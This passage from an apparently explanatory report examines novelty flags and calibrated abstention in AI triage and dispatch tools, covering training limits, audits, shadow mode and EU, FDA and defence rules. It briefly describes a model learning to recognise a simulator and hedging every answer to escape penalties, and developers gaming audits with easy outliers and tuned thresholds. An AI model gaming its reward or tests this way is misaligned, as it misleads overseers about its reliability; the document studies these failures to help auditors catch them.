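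Knowing more and guessing less are separate abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses most in the table, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly. A model with a low guessing rate can still be strong, as Gemini 4 Carbon showed by leading the firm's overall index when it appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the index to lower hallucination. These scores don't show which training method works best, because the companies' models differ in many ways besides how they were trained to abstain.

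The test also covers only facts. A model that declines to answer a question about an obscure date might still give a confident plan for an accident unlike any in its data. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research finding that deployed language models seldom hedge unless prompted to, and that they mostly overstate their confidence when asked for it.

### Self-assessment on unfamiliar cases

A model trained to abstain or to state its confidence learns when to doubt its answers from cases in its training data, so its self-assessment may fail on the unfamiliar cases where operators need a novelty flag. The reward scores only the model's outputs on training cases. Two versions of a dispatch model could therefore earn identical rewards throughout training, yet one might state 40% confidence about the Seattle caller with a sore throat while the other stated 95%.

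Damani and colleagues' results show how large the problem can be. After training the model on the questions with missing paragraphs, they tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | Calibration error, training task | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
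| Same, with a probe added | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward still did best on the other tasks, with less than half the error of training on correct answers alone. But its error was seven times as large as on the training task. If a stated confidence of 80% is off by 21 points, the model could be right only 59% of the time, which is below a threshold that many hospitals would choose.

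The order of the confidence figures carried over to other tasks better than the figures themselves. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.69 on the training task and averaged 0.68 on the others. Staff could still use the figures to decide which answers to check first, but a ranking this weak would often put a wrong answer above a right one.

Even these other tasks were fairly ordinary. The model answered about 56% of their questions correctly, and similar questions are common in the text that language models learn from. A new weapon or disease would probably be a harder test.

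Doctors may have the same weakness, since they also learn from past patients when to be unsure. But a doctor can often tell that something is odd by talking to the patient, and can change course during the conversation. A triage tool that receives a fixed set of numbers has no other information to use.

### Withholding whole families of cases

Developers could try to teach the model to recognize unfamiliarity in general by creating it on purpose. Suppose a hospital sorts its past patients into 12 families, such as poisonings, burns and heart attacks. The developer trains one copy of the triage tool without any poisonings, a second without any burns, and so on for ten of the families. Each copy then processes a mixture of patients from familiar families and from the family it missed. A flagging component receives measurements from inside each copy, and training rewards it for flagging patients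 from the missing family and penalizes it for flagging the rest. The developer keeps the last two families out of the flagging component's training and uses them for its final test.

Because of the rotation, poisonings are unfamiliar to one copy and familiar to the other nine, so the flagging component can't succeed by learning to flag every poisoning. It has to find something in how a copy processes a patient that distinguishes unfamiliar cases from familiar ones, and such a signal is more likely to work on a disease that nobody has seen.

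With 1,000 patients in each of the ten families, the developer has 10,000 unfamiliar patients but only ten kinds of unfamiliarity. If all ten families involve odd readings, the component may learn to detect odd readings and miss an unfamiliar caller whose symptoms are ordinary.

Removing a family from a large language model's training data is hardly practical, because training a new copy costs too much and almost every subject turns up somewhere in the text. Developers can instead use events that took place after the training data ended, or invent equipment and code words. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training data ended. On these, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less, so improving a model's general ability may not be enough to make it cautious in this way.

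### Simulated emergencies

Simulation can supply cases that no hospital or ship has recorded. A developer might simulate a chemical release with 40 callers, a 30-second limit for each decision and a known outcome for every choice. The developer would score the model on what happened to the callers, including those it passed to a dispatcher. Unlike training on past records, training on simulations can account for the time limit, because a flag raised too late would earn no points.

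Language models can now write convincing cases for such exercises. Sharma and colleagues built a collection of 300 descriptions of patients with mouth conditions from medical textbooks. A specialist who checked the descriptions gave them average scores of 4.86 out of 5 for completeness and 4.55 for medical plausibility. But they cover three conditions that doctors already know. Designers simulating a new disease could include only the features they imagined, and a real one might have features that they didn't expect and the model wasn't trained on.

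A model might also learn to recognise the simulator. If every simulated caller speaks in complete sentences and no real caller does, the model can get rewarded for flagging complete sentences. Developers can reduce this risk by using the same simulator for ordinary shifts, so that the model can't use the simulator's style to identify unusual cases.

### A detector outside the model

Another reply is to leave the flag to a separate detector, such as the distance measures and range checks described earlier, which needs no reward for self-assessment. But making the detector separate isn't enough. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, as large as the first, only to estimate whether an answer was right. Its calibration error still rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on other tasks. It had learned from the same questions as the first model, so it had the same gap in its experience.

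A detector is more likely to help if it uses different evidence, as Sharma and colleagues' comparison with imaginary case descriptions does. On published case reports, that method ranked a wrong diagnosis as less certain than a right one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the language models' own probabilities and 58% for agreement between repeated answers. Those cases all belonged to seven known groups of conditions, so the test measured how well the method catches errors and didn't cover new diseases.

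A model trained to predict its own errors well can be combined with a separate novelty detector. The model can flag hard but familiar cases, which the detector would let through, and the detector can flag strange inputs about which the model is wrongly confident.

### Models that abstain too much

Training that rewards abstention can make a model abstain too often. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions but cannot distinguish them from the rest. At t = 0.9, answering everything scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average, and abstaining on everything scores 0. Training for higher scores will push the model towards abstaining on every question, and it may reach that point before it has learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers can make this less likely by starting with a low penalty for wrong answers and raising it as the model improves.

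A low hallucination rate can hide the same fault. In the version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* that covers models from around September 2026, the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A rate of 1% means that the model abstains on nearly every question it can't answer correctly. Since a model this small can store few facts, it probably abstains on most of the test. A triage tool that abstained this often would rarely give the nurse a wrong answer, but it would be useless because it would rarely give an answer at all.

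Buyers therefore need to know both how often the model answers wrongly and how often it abstains on cases it would have got right. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models from 2024 and early 2025 abstained, they were usually right to, so abstaining too little was the larger problem then. That could change as developers start training models to abstain.

### Flags that shift the blame

A model can learn to hedge to avoid penalties. If a grader gives full credit for a right answer with a warning attached, and scores a wrong answer with a warning as "I don't know", the best strategy is to attach a warning to everything. Kalai and colleagues' scoring doesn't rule this out, because it sorts responses into right, wrong and abstaining, and they note that it doesn't handle phrases such as "I would guess". The Brier score prevents this by penalizing needless doubt. For an answer with a 95%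 chance of being right, stating 50% confidence instead of 95% lowers the average reward from 0.90 to 0.70.

Companies have a similar incentive. Suppose an unflagged error costs the vendor 100 in compensation and lost business, a flagged error costs it nothing, and each flag costs it 1 in complaints. The vendor gains by flagging every case with more than a 1% chance of error. If each flag costs the hospital 10 in nurses' time and saves it 100 when the tool is wrong, the hospital wants flags only on cases with more than a 10% chance of error. Flags on cases between 1% and 10% protect the vendor but cost the hospital more than they save. A contract could correct this by charging the vendor for flags beyond an agreed number, or by keeping the vendor liable for flagged errors if too many of its flags fall on cases that the tool handles well.

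Managers can create the same problem among staff. A nurse who expects to have to explain to an inquiry why she ignored a flag may call a senior doctor every time one appears, even when she can see that the patient has a sprained ankle. Seattle's fire department avoids this by not penalising dispatchers who ignore its prompts.

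## How to check from outside that the flag works

A broken detector looks much like a working one in routine use, so an outside audit has to create situations in which the two behave differently. The developer first writes down what the flag should catch, and auditors test it on unfamiliar cases. The hospital then runs it in shadow mode, nurses use it in exercises, and somebody monitors it after release. The later steps cost more and involve staff or patients, so a detector that fails an early step shouldn't reach them.

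### Claims that a test could disprove

Safety engineers start from an operational design domain, a written description of the system and the environment it should work in. Hodge and colleagues explain that every safety claim depends on this domain. A safety case then sets out the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe inside that domain. Haider and colleagues propose a similar sequence for detectors, in which developers define the domain, work out how unknown events could show up in the task, design a detector for them, set its threshold, and choose a fallback that takes over when the detector fires. An auditor can ask for each of these in writing.

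The triage tool's developer might claim that, for adults with all five vital signs recorded, the current version flags at least 90% of patients whose combination of readings is absent from the training data. The developer should also state that the tool flags at most 1% of familiar patients and takes less than a second, and list what the flag will miss, such as a poisoned patient whose complaints and readings are ordinary. If the developer claims only that the tool "flags unusual patients", no test can prove the claim wrong.

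Reading the claims can reveal a missing fallback, or a domain that leaves out children at a hospital that treats them, but it can't show that the claims are true. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the same weakness in checklists for human oversight. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but the oversight may still not work. They add that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

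### Scenario families the developer never saw

Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to check a model before release, using data that wasn't used in training. To check a novelty flag, the testers need entire kinds of cases that the developer has never seen and can't guess. If the developer trained the detector on some poisonings, new poisonings test only whether it recognises a kind of novelty it was trained on.

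The developer should hand over a frozen version of the tool with its threshold already set. Auditors should run it on their own machines, because cases sent to a vendor's server are no longer secret. They should prepare familiar and unfamiliar cases in the same way, as with simulated emergencies. They also need to confirm that the training data lack the chosen families. For a small triage model, they can check this by searching the records, but for a large language model, they would have to rely on invented equipment or recent events.

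Some test cases should be new but harmless. Haider and colleagues found that standard evaluations can mislead, depending on how the evaluator defines "unknown". A detector that reacts to every change in its surroundings scores well if every change counts as unknown, but may do badly if only dangerous changes do.

This kind of test shows which sorts of novelty the detector catches, but not how often each sort will occur or how a nurse will respond to the flag.

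### What to measure

Auditors should measure the share of novel cases the flag catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. They should also compare the model's error rates on flagged and unflagged cases to see whether the flag picks out cases the model gets wrong. They should measure response time from when the flag appears to the operator's first action that depends on it, and count operators who never respond separately, since leaving them out would make the average look too good. Finally, they should compare the share of final decisions that are right when operators have the flag and when they don't, including decisions on unflagged cases.

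The table gives invented results for the triage tool, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar patients. The last three rows come from an exercise with nurses.

| | Familiar patients | Severe hypothermia | Fume poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 20 | 95 | 25 |
| Model wrong, flagged cases | 1 | 38 | 15 |
| Model wrong, unflagged cases | 99 | 2 | 45 |
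| Median time from flag to response | 30 s | 35 s | 50 s |
| Right final decision, flags hidden | 92.0% | 70% | 45% |
| Right final decision, flags shown | 91.9% | 85% | 50% |

The detector catches 60% of the unfamiliar patients overall, but it catches 95% of those with hypothermia, which produces odd readings, and 25% of those with fume poisoning, which may not. Auditors should report the detection rate for each type of unfamiliar case separately.

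The model is wrong on 39% of flagged cases and 7% of unflagged ones. These figures depend on the mix of patients in the test. If only 1% of real patients were unfamiliar, half from each family, the model would be wrong on about 20% of flagged cases and 5% of unflagged ones. A vendor who advertised the 39% would overstate how informative a flag is to a nurse.

Per 10,000 real patients, the flags would lead to about 10 more right decisions on unfamiliar patients and about 10 fewer on familiar ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are, but auditors could easily miss the loss. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 92.0% to 91.9% in an ordinary sample would take more than a million decisions in each group. But if the harm falls only on the 1% of familiar patients who get a false flag, accuracy among them drops by 10 percentage points. About 170 decisions in each group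 would usually be enough to detect that, so an exercise should include plenty of false flags.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose instead that the detector had caught every unfamiliar case in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the flag misses nothing in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 3/n. At that miss rate, a perfect score would still occur 5% of the time, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. A perfect score in 60 trials therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 5%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit to about 8%.

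The trials have to be independent. If auditors write six scripts and change the patient's age and sex to make ten versions of each, the 60 cases may provide little more evidence than six independent ones, which would put the limit at 39%.

The limit also covers only the kinds of novelty in the test. Testing a detector on sixty patients with hypothermia provides no evidence about whether it would flag fume poisoning. Auditors could count kinds of novelty instead of patients, and a detector that passed on all of 20 kinds would probably fail on fewer than 14% of kinds. But that holds only if they drew the 20 at random from every kind that will ever occur, and nobody has such a list. A developer might also have thought of the same kinds that auditors can think of.

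### Shadow mode on live cases

Running the tool in shadow mode, with its output hidden from the nurses, shows how many flags would appear on a quiet night and on a busy one, whether they would arrive in time, and whether the hospital's data reach the tool in the format it requires. It also gives a fair measure of the model's errors, because once nurses can see the advice, it changes the care patients get and therefore the outcomes auditors would use to check it.

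A department with 150 patients a day would collect 4,500 cases in a month. If the detector flagged 45 of them, auditors could estimate its flag rate at between 0.7% and 1.3%, which is precise enough for planning. They would learn much less about the unfamiliar cases the detector missed. If one patient in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the month would include only four or five, and staff would have to find the missed ones among thousands of unflagged records. A type of accident that happens once every three years has about a 3% chance of happening that month.

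Hiding the output is an ethical problem when a flag suggests that a patient is in danger. The hospital could have a doctor who isn't treating the patients review the flags, and agree beforehand when that doctor should step in. It would then need to mark each case where the doctor stepped in when reporting the results, because the tool influenced that patient's care.

### Exercises with planted cases

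Shadow mode can't show how operators respond to the flag, so the next step is to let them use it on timed cases with known answers. Similarly, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, suggests that systems include a "forced error mode" to test users' judgment and possible overconfidence.

An exercise for triage nurses would mix ordinary patients with unfamiliar ones and show the flags to a randomly chosen half of the nurses. Some unfamiliar patients should have no flag, to test whether nurses who have come to rely on the flags check less when none appears. In a headquarters, the exercise should continue until the commander decides, so that auditors can see whether the briefings conveyed the warning to the commander.

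Langer and colleagues describe studies of this type, in which auditors record whether people notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the outputs that need overriding. But the studies require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a study when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That is sensible for many requirements, but a checklist can't show whether a dispatcher will act on a flag within 30 seconds.

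People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. An exercise has to include far more unfamiliar cases and false flags than real work does, or it would take months, and nurses who expect trouble will probably respond faster. Planting cases unannounced in normal shifts would be more realistic but could do harm, because an ambulance might go to an invented caller instead of a real one.

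### Monitoring after release

A rise in flags can be a sign that the model needs retraining, as COMPOSER's developers suggested. The hospital has to decide beforehand what counts as a rise. Suppose it sees 1,000 patients a week and the detector normally flags 10 of them. If flags occur independently, chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one week in 290, so a rule to review the model after any week with 20 or more flags would cause a needless review every five or six years. In practice, flags cluster in flu season or when a sensor fails, so needless reviews would be more frequent.

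If a new disease affected 5% of patients and the detector caught half of the cases, the weekly count would rise to about 35 and trigger a review almost at once. If the disease affected only 1%, the count would average 15 and reach 20 in about one week in eight, so the review might come two months late. A disease with ordinary readings might never trigger a review. The hospital should also investigate a fall in the number of flags, because an update may have broken the detector.

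Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan before release how to respond to such alerts. The plan would cover what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's seriousness and how to fix the cause. Staff at the hospital could first check the data feed, then look for what the flagged patients have in common and measure the model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has dropped, the hospital could stop using the model for those patients until the developer has retrained it.

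Counting flags can't reveal the cases that the detector misses. To find them, the hospital would need to review a random sample of unflagged patients as well as reported mistakes. Reports alone would be misleading, since staff check flagged patients more closely and so find more of the errors among them.

### How a poor detector can pass

The simplest way to pass an audit with a poor detector is to fill the test with easy outliers. If the test's 100 unfamiliar cases are 90 sensor faults and 10 rare diseases, and the detector catches every fault but only 2 of the diseases, the developer can report a catch rate of 92%.

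A developer can also tune the threshold to the test. If the familiar patients in the test are mostly young adults with few illnesses, few of them will get high unfamiliarity scores. The developer can then set a low threshold that catches most of the unfamiliar cases and still flags only 1% of the familiar ones. On a ward full of elderly patients, the same threshold might flag 10% of the familiar cases. A developer who expected complaints about false alarms could raise the threshold after the audit, and the hospital would then be using a threshold that nobody had tested.

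A detector can also pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. Suppose it catches half of unfamiliar cases on average and must catch 14 out of 20 to pass. It has about a 6% chance of passing a single test, but a 45% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with new cases each time. Auditors can prevent this by using larger tests and publishing every attempt.

All of this can happen without dishonesty, because developers naturally test on the outliers they can get and adjust the threshold until the results look good. The remedies are the same whether or not the developer is honest. Auditors choose the cases, the developer fixes the version and threshold before seeing any results, and the hospital checks that the installed version is the one that passed.

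### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The list in Annex III, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatch or triage emergency patients. Those duties would apply to a dispatcher's or triage nurse's tool in Europe. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the watch officer's tool.

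The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on them continues.

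A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A hospital that buys an existing triage tool in 2028 therefore can't assume the tool meets the requirements.

The duty closest to a novelty flag concerns human oversight. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require the system to tell them that a case is unfamiliar, and a provider might argue that training and a good manual are enough. Recital 73, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closer because it calls for mechanisms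 that "guide and inform" the overseer about when to intervene. But recitals only help courts interpret the law and don't create duties.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a vendor can warn nurses about the bias but can't give them more time with each patient.

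The EU AI Act covers robustness in a separate article, *Article 15*, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Recital 75 gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". This would be abstention, but the recital doesn't mention telling the operator why the system has stopped. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act doesn't adequately specify what robustness means or how to assess it.

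The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, recommends that a system send alerts when its robustness is compromised and shut down if the people responsible don't respond within a safe time. Those people could be technicians, though, so a nurse using it might not learn of the problem until the system shuts down.

The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release but, as Flehmig and colleagues point out, doesn't prescribe a technique. The Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027. A vendor could probably satisfy the monitoring duty with regular accuracy reports that nurses never see. The duty to report serious incidents has also moved to the new dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

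### American medical rules, aviation and defence

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices and exempts the rest. Its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains the four criteria for exemption. One is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. For software to meet this criterion, the FDA recommends, among other things, that the output show "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

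That comes close to a flag for gross faults. But the guidance excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time for such a review. It also says that automation bias increases when action is urgent. The recommendation is therefore aimed at software for less urgent decisions, and a tool for emergency triage would normally still count as a device. The National Law Review notes that an earlier approach, which ruled out time-critical software under a different criterion, remains in at least one place in the text.

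The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't set out what a regulated device must do. A separate FDA draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release. Manufacturers can use such monitoring to detect that a model is getting worse, but nurses get no warning from it about the patient in front of them.

Aviation guidance is more explicit. In a 2024 paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the operating domain and to tell users when they don't. This is essentially a novelty flag that covers both the range and distribution of inputs, but the paper is not legally binding. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to civil aviation indirectly. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed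 rules under the EU's aviation law.

American defence policy concentrates on testing. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests before use, new tests after changes and an interface that gives operators feedback on the system's status. It doesn't cover systems that only advise. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles are broader. They call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to detect unintended consequences, but don't specify a message to the operator about unfamiliar inputs. A navy that wanted such a message on the watch officer's screen could write it into the contract, along with the false-alarm rate and the right to test the system on aircraft that the vendor has never seen.
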